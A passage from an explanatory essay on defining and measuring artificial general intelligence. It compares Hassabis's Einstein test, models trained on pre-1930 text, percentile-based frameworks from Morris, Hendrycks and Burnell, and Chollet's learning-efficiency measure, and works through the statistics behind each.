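But so did the astronomers, and they were as generally intelligent as anyone. The same happened with special relativity. Michelson and Morley failed in 1887 to detect the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, but Michelson went on believing in it, according to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*. Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink by just enough to hide it. Both were among the best physicists alive. If Lorentz would have failed a test, a machine's failure on it can't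 show that the machine lacks general intelligence. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, says science needs "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed". That ability is valuable, but by his description nearly all scientists lack it.

Passing the general relativity test would be more informative than failing it, but less conclusive than Hassabis suggests. In New Delhi, he said that if a machine passed, "that would be AGI". But his definition of AGI requires all human abilities, and discovering relativity is only one of them. A machine that found general relativity but couldn't plan a trip, compose a fugue or follow a conversation would pass the test without meeting his definition.

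The organisers also have to tell the machine what to work on without giving it hints. A question about falling boxes would give away much of the answer, and even "find a better theory of gravity" is a hint, because few physicists in 1911 thought gravity was the problem. The organisers need to keep the chosen discovery secret from the developers, who could otherwise train for it. They also have to limit the number of attempts. If a machine produces a million theories and a modern physicist picks out the one that looks like Einstein's, then the physicist has recognised the right theory, which Lorentz couldn't do, and the machine hasn't.

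### Models that have not read about relativity

Disguising the problem for a current model would be easier than building a new model from old books. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues do this in *AInstein*, restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical vocabulary. The disguise doesn't work for relativity. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI language model had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's did, and which patched up the old view. The test covered three historical episodes and two invented ones, with twelve trials each. The model was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names, but only 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, when the names were replaced. Only relativity stayed at 100 per cent, because the model recognised its algebra whatever the symbols were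 called. Without relativity, the disguised score falls to 35 per cent.

So a fair Einstein test needs a model that has never seen the answer, and several groups have trained models only on old text. The table compares three of them with a small modern model. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, who built TypewriterLM, report the scores in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). ARC is a set of multiple-choice school science questions, mostly with four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

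| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Relativity left to find | ARC, easy set (%) | ARC, hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | special and general | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | general | 43.3 | 27.9 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | neither | 55.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | neither | 77.4 | 51.6 |

GPT-1900 comes closest to a real attempt. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the page for one version, describes a plan to train a base model on text from before 1900, give it five passes through physics texts of the period, teach it to follow instructions, and finish with "discovery RL", a form of training by reward. No one has reported that this or any similar model rediscovered relativity.

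Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, quote Hassabis's question as one reason to build such models, but their own model can't be used for that test, since both theories were in print long before 1930. Instead, they tested it on programming in Python, which was new to it. After seeing some examples, talkie wrote a few correct programs, all either single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions, though the task is far easier than deriving field equations.

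Keeping later text out of the training data is hard. Libraries stamp old books, editors add introductions, and catalogues get dates wrong. Despite its filters, talkie has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The standard GPT-1900 base contains some text from after 1900, so its developer trained a stricter one. Modern models can also leak knowledge when they help with the later stages of training, and Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to grade talkie's answers. A single page about curved space would spoil an Einstein test, and the organisers might never find it.

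The models are also too weak for their failure to mean much. On the harder school questions GPT-1900 does no better than guessing, and a system that can't do school science won't overturn Newton. The models also lack material that Einstein had. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, mostly library books, while much of the physics that Einstein read was in German. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT of 2022. If that is roughly the limit, nobody can run the test on a model trained like today's best, because too little was in print.

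Hassabis could reply that a machine is missing something if it needs a thousand times more text than Einstein did. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for thirty years would get through about 1.3 billion words, which is more than Einstein needed and a small fraction of what TypewriterLM had. This is a fair criticism of how machines learn, but it isn't an argument for judging them by Einstein, because most people learn from as little text as he did and never find a theory of gravity.

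### Importance and usage

Other defenders of the best-human bar focus more on consequences than on brains. They argue that most of humanity's power comes from things that most people can't do. A machine with only ordinary abilities would not cure diseases, design better machines or pose the danger that people worried about, so a definition that includes it describes something of little interest.

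There is some simple mathematics behind this. Let aᵢ be the ability of person i. In work such as driving or nursing, what a society gets is roughly the sum,

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ,

because each person's work adds to everyone else's. In discovery it is closer to the maximum,

max(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ),

because once one person has found relativity, everyone has it. A machine with average ability adds a good deal to the sum and nothing to the maximum. If discoveries are what change the world, the top of the range matters and the middle doesn't.

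But a machine that could do only what nearly everyone can do would also change the world if it were available in unlimited numbers at a few pence an hour. It would transform a great many jobs without discovering anything. And a machine can surpass the best human experts at a task without being general. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, helped win Hassabis a Nobel prize in 2024 and can't hold a conversation. Importance and generality can therefore each exist without the other. The argument gives us a reason to watch for machines with rare abilities, but it shares a weakness with the warning argument for the low bar: it is about which machines deserve attention, not which are generally intelligent.

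One argument for this bar is that "AGI" already had a meaning. For some fifteen years before chatbots, people who wrote about AGI meant a machine that could do its own science and perhaps take control from humans. Readers who learned the word from them will expect such a machine when they hear that AGI has arrived. On this view, applying the word to current systems changes its meaning.

Past usage is more mixed than that. The best-known book about the danger is *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, also attributes the catastrophe to superintelligence. In his 1970 forecast, Minsky used "an average human being" as the standard and treated genius as a separate, later stage. Past usage shows that someone who announces AGI today should expect to be misunderstood, but it doesn't show which of the two meanings is correct.

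### Has a language model ever had an original idea?

In 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth judged language models by whether they had contributed anything important to science. He wrote that they had memorised more than any person could and had still made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Abram Demski, another AI researcher, quoted the claim and asked for counterexamples.

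Examples of language models producing new ideas include a rumour and some published cases. In the rumour, a chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis asked a language model, which explained what was going wrong and proposed a change that worked. The chemist could then find no sign of the idea online. In one published case, a Google DeepMind system called FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any known before. Its language model wrote millions of programs, and a few of them worked. In another, three mathematicians credited language models with suggesting a conjecture and a neater proof of it than their own, which they picked out from many wrong ones.

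The mathematicians' paper didn't persuade Wyeth. He replied that the mathematicians had proved the result first and that it might not have been new. His standard was "conceptual knowledge production", and he said that proving any open conjecture would count, provided nobody had made it up for the purpose. One participant thought this was an unfair way to assign credit. Mathematicians also have many half-formed ideas and discard most of them, so when a machine produces the ideas and a person discards the bad ones, both have contributed. If people take all the credit until the machine can do every part alone, its first "original idea" will look like a sudden leap.

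By Wyeth's own standard, the count is no longer zero. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that AI systems at Google DeepMind solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 2026. The debate has since shifted to who chooses the problems. Hassabis had already said in January 2026 that solving any number of Erdős problems would fall far short of true invention. The physicist Suvrat Raju, quoted in Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, says that current models lack "scientific taste", the ability to pick a question worth asking.

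The usual reply to Wyeth, and now to Raju, is that most people have never had an original scientific insight either, so if a lack of breakthroughs shows a lack of general intelligence, nearly everyone lacks it. Millions must have looked at a map of the Atlantic without concluding that the continents had moved. Farmers bred animals for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace saw that something similar might happen in nature.

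This reply is right about any one person, but somebody did work out that the continents move, and humanity as a whole has had many such insights. Wyeth was writing about the whole record of language models, which hundreds of millions of people had used. A single person's record is the wrong one to compare with that.

### "That would be superintelligence"

Defenders of the high bar face two complaints about the name. The first is that no individual meets the bar, as Chen and colleagues argue using the examples of Curie and Einstein. This complaint applies fully to Hassabis's definition, which Einstein would not meet because he did not found a school of painting. Hassabis could say that he is setting a goal for machines, not grading people, but then he would have to stop calling the goal human-level, or at least explain each time that no human has reached it.

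The second complaint is that this level is already called superintelligence. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Elon Musk objected to the Einstein test, arguing that Einstein was the great exception and that a machine that matched him would therefore be a superintelligence. Kantrowitz put a similar point to Hassabis, who answered, "Of course not". Hassabis said that individual people had come up with such theories, whereas a superintelligence would do things that no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or taking in data directly from weather satellites.

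Legg's definition partly supports Hassabis. A machine exactly as good as the best person in every field doesn't greatly exceed the best person in any field, so it isn't a superintelligence in Legg's sense. But Hassabis's own dividing line could class a machine as human-level when hardly anyone would describe it that way. Suppose a machine found general relativity in an afternoon, and a comparable theory every afternoon after that. A human brain can produce theories of that sort, so on his account the machine might be no more than human-level.

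This disagreement is mostly about words. Hassabis and Legg seem to expect much the same machine at much the same time, but Legg has an extra name for what comes before it. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports that Hassabis, speaking in New Delhi, expects AGI in five to eight years, which means between 2031 and 2034. Legg's forecast for "full AGI" gives the same years if his minimal kind arrives in 2028. The choice of words still affects what the public hears. The Asia Business Daily's headline said that AGI "must surpass human intelligence", but in the quotation below it, Hassabis required only the full range of human abilities.

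### One machine, many copies

The best answer to the objection that no individual passes is that a company can run a million copies of a model at once after training it. The natural comparison is therefore with a million people, some of whom are very unusual, rather than with one individual like Einstein.

Some arithmetic shows what difference this makes. Suppose one person in a million makes a major discovery in the course of a lifetime, and call this chance q. If a single machine works for the equivalent of one lifetime and discovers nothing, we learn almost nothing, because a person would nearly always do the same. If N machines each work for a lifetime, and each has the same independent chance as a person, the probability that none of them succeeds is

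(1 − q)ᴺ ≈ e^(−qN).

For N = 3 million that is about 5 per cent, so three million lifetimes of work without one discovery would be good evidence that the machines lack something that people have. The fact that most people never discover anything could easily explain one machine's failure, but it would be a poor explanation for the failure of all three million.

The comparison is weaker for present systems, for two reasons. A conversation with a chatbot is much shorter than a lifetime of work, and the chatbot doesn't keep learning from one conversation to the next. Einstein spent eight years getting from the falling observer to the finished theory, and he could build on what he had learned the year before. Hassabis says that no one has yet solved how to get a model to keep learning in this way. Because a billion short conversations would all start from the same point, they may be closer to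 one person repeating the same first morning at work than to a billion people.

The other problem is that copies don't differ from one another as people do. A thousand copies of Bo still can't prove a theorem, because Bo can't. The figure of 5 per cent was based on each machine having an independent chance, but if one copy of a model has a blind spot, all of them have it. Running the model with different instructions or some randomness adds a little variety, but probably much less than a million different upbringings would. For copies to resemble a population, they would have to be able to learn different things and become as different as Ana, Bo and Carl.

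If they can, the best-human bar begins to look reasonable. Three such copies could do all five tasks between them, as the three people can, although no single copy or person could do more than three. The paradigm-case argument then fails, because humanity as a whole passes. But the defender has made two concessions. The bar now applies to a whole collection of machines that can learn, so one machine's failure to do everything no longer counts against it. And "as good as a human" has become "as good as humanity", which is a harder standard than the best-human bar itself, because it includes building particle accelerators and everything else that people can only build together.

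## Bars set by typical or educated adults

Nobody could test a machine on everything that any person has ever done, and a test of what nearly everyone can do leaves out most skilled work. Researchers have therefore looked for a bar in between. They often pick a group of adults and measure what share of them the machine outperforms, which is its percentile in that group. The 50th percentile is the median, the score of the person in the middle. A machine can be above the median of one group and well below that of another, so a percentile means little unless readers know who is in the group.

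### Percentiles of people who have the skill

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade AI systems by how well they do a task and by how many tasks they do that well. Most of the authors, including Legg, worked at Google DeepMind. They complain that Legg's "typically" leaves open which tasks and which people. They compare machines with adults "who possess the relevant skill". For example, they would measure a machine's English writing only against adults who are literate and fluent in English.

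For a skill that nearly every adult has, this changes little. For a rare skill it changes a great deal. Suppose that a share s of adults has the skill, that the machine does better than a share q of those adults, and that everyone without the skill does worse than the machine. The machine then outperforms a share

1 − s(1 − q)

of all adults. The table works this out for a skill that everyone has and for one that 1 adult in 100 has.

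| Level in Morris and colleagues | Standard | All adults outperformed, if everyone has the skill | All adults outperformed, if 1 in 100 has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | – | – |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | 50% | 99.5% |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | 90% | 99.9% |
| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | 99% | 99.99% |
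| 5, Superhuman | better than every person | 100% | 100% |

For everyday skills, "Competent" means ordinary ability, but a machine that is Competent at heart surgery has to be as good as the median heart surgeon. Morris and colleagues call "Competent AGI" the best match for several older definitions, including Legg's. Competent AGI requires far more than people can typically do, unless the list of tasks contains no rare skills.

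If each task is compared only with adults who have the skill, Ana is the median for theorems, because only she can prove them, and Bo is the median for Mandarin and Carl for fugues. A machine that was Competent at all five tasks would have to match all three people, as the composite human does. Morris and colleagues avoid this in part by asking for "most" cognitive tasks rather than all. If "most" means more than half, three tasks out of five are enough, and Ana, Bo and Carl all pass. Morris and colleagues decline to give a figure but expect it to be "a very high percentage" that probably falls short of 100. At 80 per cent, a person would need four of the five tasks, and all three would fail.

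The framework also contains something close to the shared-ability bar. Morris and colleagues say you can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. So a machine might pass nearly all of a long list of specialist tasks and still not qualify as an AGI because it couldn't plan a trip.

Readers easily overlook the word "skilled". *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises the levels as the share of "people" that a system outperforms, with Competent meaning more than 50 per cent and Expert more than 90 per cent. By that definition, if 1 adult in 100 has a skill, even the worst of them is an Expert. Morris and colleagues make a similar mistake when they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. By their own rule, they should have compared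 it with people who can draw.

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT the lowest of the five ratings, "Emerging AGI". It could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but was still at the Emerging level for most tasks, including mathematics. They proposed no benchmark, so the rating was a judgment. Before there could be one, they said, someone would have to decide which tasks to include and how many a machine must pass.

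### A well-educated adult in ten parts

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a machine with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They supply a list of tasks taken from the psychology of intelligence testing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers had argued about general intelligence largely without consulting that literature.

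The psychological model is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Over more than a century, psychologists gave people many different tests and looked at which scores tended to rise and fall together. For example, someone who is good at one kind of memory test is usually good at certain others. From these patterns, the psychologists inferred a small number of broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones.

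Hendrycks and colleagues score a machine on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a machine with all 100 points counts as an AGI. They divide each ability's points among narrower abilities. Mathematics, for instance, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. The definition describes tasks and gives examples, but it has no fixed set of questions. An evaluator decides whether the machine can do the tasks, so two evaluators may arrive at somewhat different totals.

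| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

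GPT-5's scores are very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. The memory tasks include recalling, a day later, the name of someone the system met or the ending of a novel draft it read. Developers work around the gap by letting a model reread very long documents or search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make a system look more general than it is.

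Both scores are now old, but Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only these two models in August 2026. Later systems would probably do better on at least some of the tasks. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, which means working out unstated rules from feedback. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal without instructions. That score can't be turned into a new total, because ARC-AGI-3 is a different test and doesn't measure whether Astra would remember anything the next day.

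GPT-5's 57 points count the credit it got for tasks. They don't mean that it is better than 57 per cent of well-educated adults, or 57 per cent as intelligent as one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero. But the amnesia example also raises a doubt about requiring all 100 points. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories and still reason, talk and do algebra as well as before, and few of us would say that this person had lost general intelligence.

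Hendrycks and colleagues' definition uses a well-educated adult as its comparison, but they say that full marks represent a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a college degree. Their sample questions ask for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto (a pose with the weight on one leg) in ancient sculpture. Others involve calculus, telling which of two notes is higher, and following a stream of images and a stream of sounds at the same time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of ways to judge claims about AGI, therefore seems too generous when it praises the definition for specifying its comparison group precisely.

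Many graduates could do any one of these things, but probably few could do them all. The definition of general knowledge makes this even more likely, because it includes anything important enough that most well-educated people "have been exposed to it". Most people who studied chemistry at school have been exposed to the shapes of molecules, but most have forgotten them. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not describing "a superhuman aggregate" of everything educated people know, and their list is indeed much shorter than that. But it may still describe a composite of people who each remember a different part of their education.

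### Ten faculties and a representative sample

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving such a test to people to find out how many pass. The group, which is also at Google DeepMind and includes Morris and Legg, complains that earlier efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance.

They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight. The faculties describe what a system can do, not how it does it.

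The protocol has three stages:

1. Evaluators test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that nobody can train on them, and someone independent should check them. They should also vary in format and in how hard people find them.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and the same access to tools.
3. For each faculty, the evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

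Burnell and colleagues say the people in the second stage should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, such as a US high-school diploma. They want a wide range of people, but they also want to predict how a system will do in real situations, which often require knowledge that people gain by adulthood and through schooling. Unlike the "skilled adults" of 2023, this group stays the same for every task, so it includes people who have never written code even when the task is coding.

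Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system below the sample's median on at least one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range, but the researchers would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

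A footnote considers a stricter test, in which the system must equal the best score in the sample on every faculty. The caption under the picture of the third profile describes this test, while the main text uses the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The best scorer in a random sample of n people outperforms, on average, a share n/(n + 1) of the population. That is about 99 per cent for a sample of 100 and 99.99 per cent for a sample of 10,000, so recruiting more people would tend to raise the bar. With a larger sample, the estimate of the 99th percentile stays roughly the same but becomes more precise.

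Using the sample's maximum wouldn't make this a best-human bar either, because a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of including someone with a one-in-a-million talent. *Superhuman* in the 2023 levels means better than every living person, and *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further by comparing its top level with ensembles of experts.

### Average at everything

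Very few people may be above the median on all ten faculties, because half of the sample is below the median on each faculty, and it isn't the same half each time. Requiring this of a machine may therefore set a higher bar than matching a slightly better than average person.

How few depends on how closely the faculties go together. If they were independent, like ten tosses of a coin, the share of people above all ten medians would be

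(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, so assuming the ten scores are independent underestimates the share of people who score above the median on all ten. At the other extreme, if the scores were perfectly correlated, the share would be 1 in 2, because the same people would be above the median every time.

For a case in between, suppose the scores are jointly normal and any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5. Joint normality means roughly that each faculty's scores follow a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them. One can then write a person's score on faculty i as

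Xᵢ = (Z + Eᵢ)/√2,

where Z is a general component that affects all ten scores and Eᵢ is a component that affects only faculty i. All eleven components are independent and have the same bell curve centred on zero. The person is above the median on faculty i when Z + Eᵢ > 0, or in other words when Z > −Eᵢ. To be above it on all ten, Z has to be larger than each of −E₁, …, −E₁₀. Since the bell curve is symmetrical, Z and these ten numbers amount to eleven independent draws from the same curve, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be the largest. The share of people is therefore exactly 1 in 11.

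The same model gives the other figures in this table.

| Correlation between any two faculties | People above the median on all ten | People in the top 1% on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.8 | about 1 in 4 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |

Unless the ten scores are almost perfectly correlated, most people miss a bar of "median on everything", because many who reach the median on one score fall below it on another.

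Burnell and colleagues say that a machine with this profile can "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This is true for each faculty separately. Across all ten, a machine exactly at every median matches only people who are at or below the median in every faculty. By symmetry, that is again 1 in 11 people when the correlations between faculties are 0.5.

Their description of the 99th-percentile profile is more accurate. At most 1 per cent of people beat a machine with that profile on any one faculty, so at most 10 per cent beat it on one or more of the ten. The machine therefore matches or beats at least 90 per cent of people on all ten, however scores on the faculties are correlated.

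The calculation also weakens their claim that lagging behind humans on even one faculty would clearly show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means scoring below the median, ten people in eleven would fail this test too. The best reply is that people who fall below a median usually don't fall far below it. A woman at the 40th percentile for attention can still follow a conversation, while a machine that is strong in some faculties may have almost no ability in another, as GPT-5 did with long-term memory.

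That is a reason to set a floor rather than demand the median. If the floor were the 5th percentile on every faculty, at least half of the sample would pass whatever the correlations between faculties, and about three-quarters would pass if the correlations were 0.5. The floor alone would be too easy, since a machine could pass by scoring at the 6th percentile on everything. But evaluators could also require the machine's average score to reach the median average score in the sample. Strengths could then make up for moderate weaknesses, as they do in people, but not for the complete absence of an ability.

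Someone might still want a machine to reach the median on everything for practical reasons. An accountant's poor sense of space doesn't matter to the company that hires her, because she doesn't work as a surveyor, but the same weakness would matter in a machine that the company used for both accounts and surveys. It is therefore sensible for a buyer to ask for median ability on everything, though this is closer to a description of a good workforce than of a person.

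### Measurable bars and arbitrary ones

These frameworks let people find out whether their claims are wrong. For example, other researchers can check a claim that a machine is at the 70th percentile of a stated sample for reasoning. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Morris says that people appreciate having "a very practical, empirical definition". Grades also let people agree on what a machine can do even if they disagree about what "AGI" means. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work, at their Exceptional level, and the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI at their Emerging level.

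Morris and colleagues also associate Expert AGI with job losses across many industries, and Exceptional AGI and above with the most extreme risks. But the connection between these measures and real work is still mostly unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in practice. The three profiles they present are of hypothetical systems, and they found large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

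One objection is that this comparison builds in schooling. A herder who never went to school is as clear an example of general intelligence as a graduate, yet Burnell and colleagues would leave him out of the sample. In a rich country, this exclusion makes little difference to the median. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) cites US Census figures showing that 9 per cent of Americans aged 25 and over had no high-school diploma in 2022. Even if all of them scored below everyone else, the median of the remaining 91 per cent would be only at the 54.5th percentile of the whole group. If "well-educated" meant having a bachelor's degree, as 37 per cent did, the graduates' median could be as high as the 81.5th percentile. Both figures would be higher in countries where fewer people finish secondary school.

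Schooling also affects the choice of tasks, and changing the sample can't fix that. Hendrycks and colleagues include calculus and give three points for English usage, which a professor in Beijing who knew no English would lose. They acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and to a culture, and suggest that others adapt them. A defender can fairly add that the tests measure how useful a machine would be in an office, where people read, write and calculate. They are a weaker measure of general intelligence, because people were generally intelligent long before there were schools.

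Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a broader objection. He argues that people differ so much in culture, education and access to tools that "human-level" has no definite meaning, and he calls it a sociological comparison, not a definition. This is a problem for the bare phrase "as good as a human", but much less of one for Burnell and colleagues, who state the sample and require the same tools and instructions for people and machines. Majumdar holds that a claim about AGI makes sense only relative to stated tasks, measures and resources, and the protocol from Burnell and colleagues is an attempt to state them. They concede that tools remain a difficulty. For example, a test of historical knowledge no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

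The cut-off is also arbitrary. Nothing important happens between the 49th percentile and the 51st, but a machine that crosses the median might go from "not AGI" to "AGI". The usual reply is that we live with many such lines, like the voting age, and that fixing the line at least stops people from moving it when a machine gets close. Publishing a line doesn't always have this effect. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, an opinion piece from a consultancy, complains that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but argued in September 2026 from a different list of requirements, some of which look more like superintelligence.

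Reporting the whole profile, as Burnell and colleagues do and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, removes the need for a line unless somebody insists on a yes-or-no answer. Moving the line a few points would matter less than changing the comparison group or how the faculties are combined. Using graduates instead of all American adults could raise the median by more than 30 percentile points. Requiring the median on each of ten faculties, instead of on average, could cut the share of people who pass from a half to an eleventh.

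## Judging the capacity to learn, and whether most people could learn what specialists do

A herder who never went to school would do badly on a test that includes calculus, but he might have learned calculus if somebody had taught him. The shared-ability bar, the best-human bar and the percentiles in between don't measure this potential, only the skills people already have. Some researchers would rather measure what can be learned. They consider people generally intelligent because people can pick up skills that nobody built into them, and they think a machine should have to do the same.

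Judging the capacity to learn shifts the disagreement to whether most people could learn to do what specialists do. If they could, the gap between the bars mainly reflects who happened to study what; otherwise, it reflects a real difference in ability.

### The same rating after different amounts of practice

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, made the best-known case for judging by learning. Chollet, who worked at Google at the time, points out that developers can buy skill. If they build enough knowledge of a game into a program, or let it practise without limit, it can become as good at that game as they like and remain useless at everything else. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. For a single task, his formula comes down to

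(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

A system's intelligence is the average of this quantity over a chosen range of tasks, weighted toward the tasks that the person measuring it cares about most. Chollet also averages over the different ways training could go, so a learner that reaches the required skill only some of the time gets a lower score.

Skill is the learner's average score on new examples of the task after training. Chollet usually fixes a level that counts as good enough and asks what it takes to get there. The other three terms rely on a measure from the mathematics of information. Let s be the shortest computer program that does the task well enough, and let H(s) be its length. H(s | x) is the length of the shortest program that could produce s with the help of x. If L is the learner before any training, then

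priors = [H(s) − H(s | L)] / H(s).

This is the share of the solution that the learner starts with, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Experience is the sum of the relevant new information that the learner receives at each step of training, again divided by H(s). Repeated information counts again only if the learner failed to absorb it before. Chollet gives the example of a 100-step course. He counts ten steps of experience for a fast learner that gets all it needs from the first ten, and 100 for a slow learner that needs them all.

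Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond the training. It is the share of s that is still missing given the untrained learner and the shortest program that would have got everything right during training. In one of Chollet's illustrations, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A learner that had remembered both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

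Now suppose that Ana and Bo take up chess and both reach a rating of 1,500, Ana after 300 hours and Bo after 1,200. A test of skill can't tell them apart. Let both have priors of 0.2 and face a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Let Ana's practice amount to 0.8 of experience and Bo's to four times as much, and set skill at 1, since it is the same for both. Then

Ana: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.50

Bo: 0.5 / (0.2 + 3.2) ≈ 0.15

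A program that came with a complete method for playing at 1,500 would have priors of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0. It would score 0, although it plays as well as they do.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for real chess players, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests and says he doesn't claim it is the one true definition.

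The formula also doesn't settle where the bar should be, because anyone who uses it still has to choose the tasks, the level of skill that is good enough, and how efficient a learner must be to count as general. A machine that learns chess as Bo does might compare well with most people and badly with Ana. Chollet's advice on comparing machines with people combines the two standards. He says the machine should be able to learn the same range of tasks as a typical human, and should then be compared on how efficiently it reaches the skill of a human expert. He also says that every system in a comparison must be able to reach the chosen level, so he seems to assume that a typical human can become an expert. That assumption needs checking.

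It is also hard to decide when experience begins. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while developers train self-driving systems on far more driving than anyone does in a lifetime. But a 17-year-old has already spent about 100,000 waking hours watching things move and guessing what people will do next. If she needs 30 hours of lessons, counting from birth gives her more than 3,000 times as much experience. Chollet treats what people are born with as priors and recommends comparing only systems whose priors are similar. That is hard to arrange for a language model, because by the time anyone gives it a task, it has already read more than any person could.

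Efficiency may also matter less for machines than for people, because a company has to train a machine only once and can then copy it. A machine that needed a thousand lifetimes of practice to learn accountancy could still do everybody's accounts. But it could not learn to solve problems for which nobody had a thousand lifetimes of examples, and these include most new problems.

### Working out what one doesn't know

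Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defines AGI as a system that can take on a job it has never learned and work out how to do it. In *What do I mean by artificial general intelligence*, he observes that to improve today's AI at a task, developers have to collect data, build training environments and make a new model. With AGI, copies of a single design would learn every job in the economy by themselves. People learned all these jobs with a brain that has barely changed in 100,000 years. Nobody had to breed a new kind of human to drive cars, because an ordinary person can learn after a few hours of practice.

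Byrnes also points out that a cheap robot can already do the laundry and make coffee if a person controls it remotely. The robot's body is therefore good enough for these jobs, and its software limits it.

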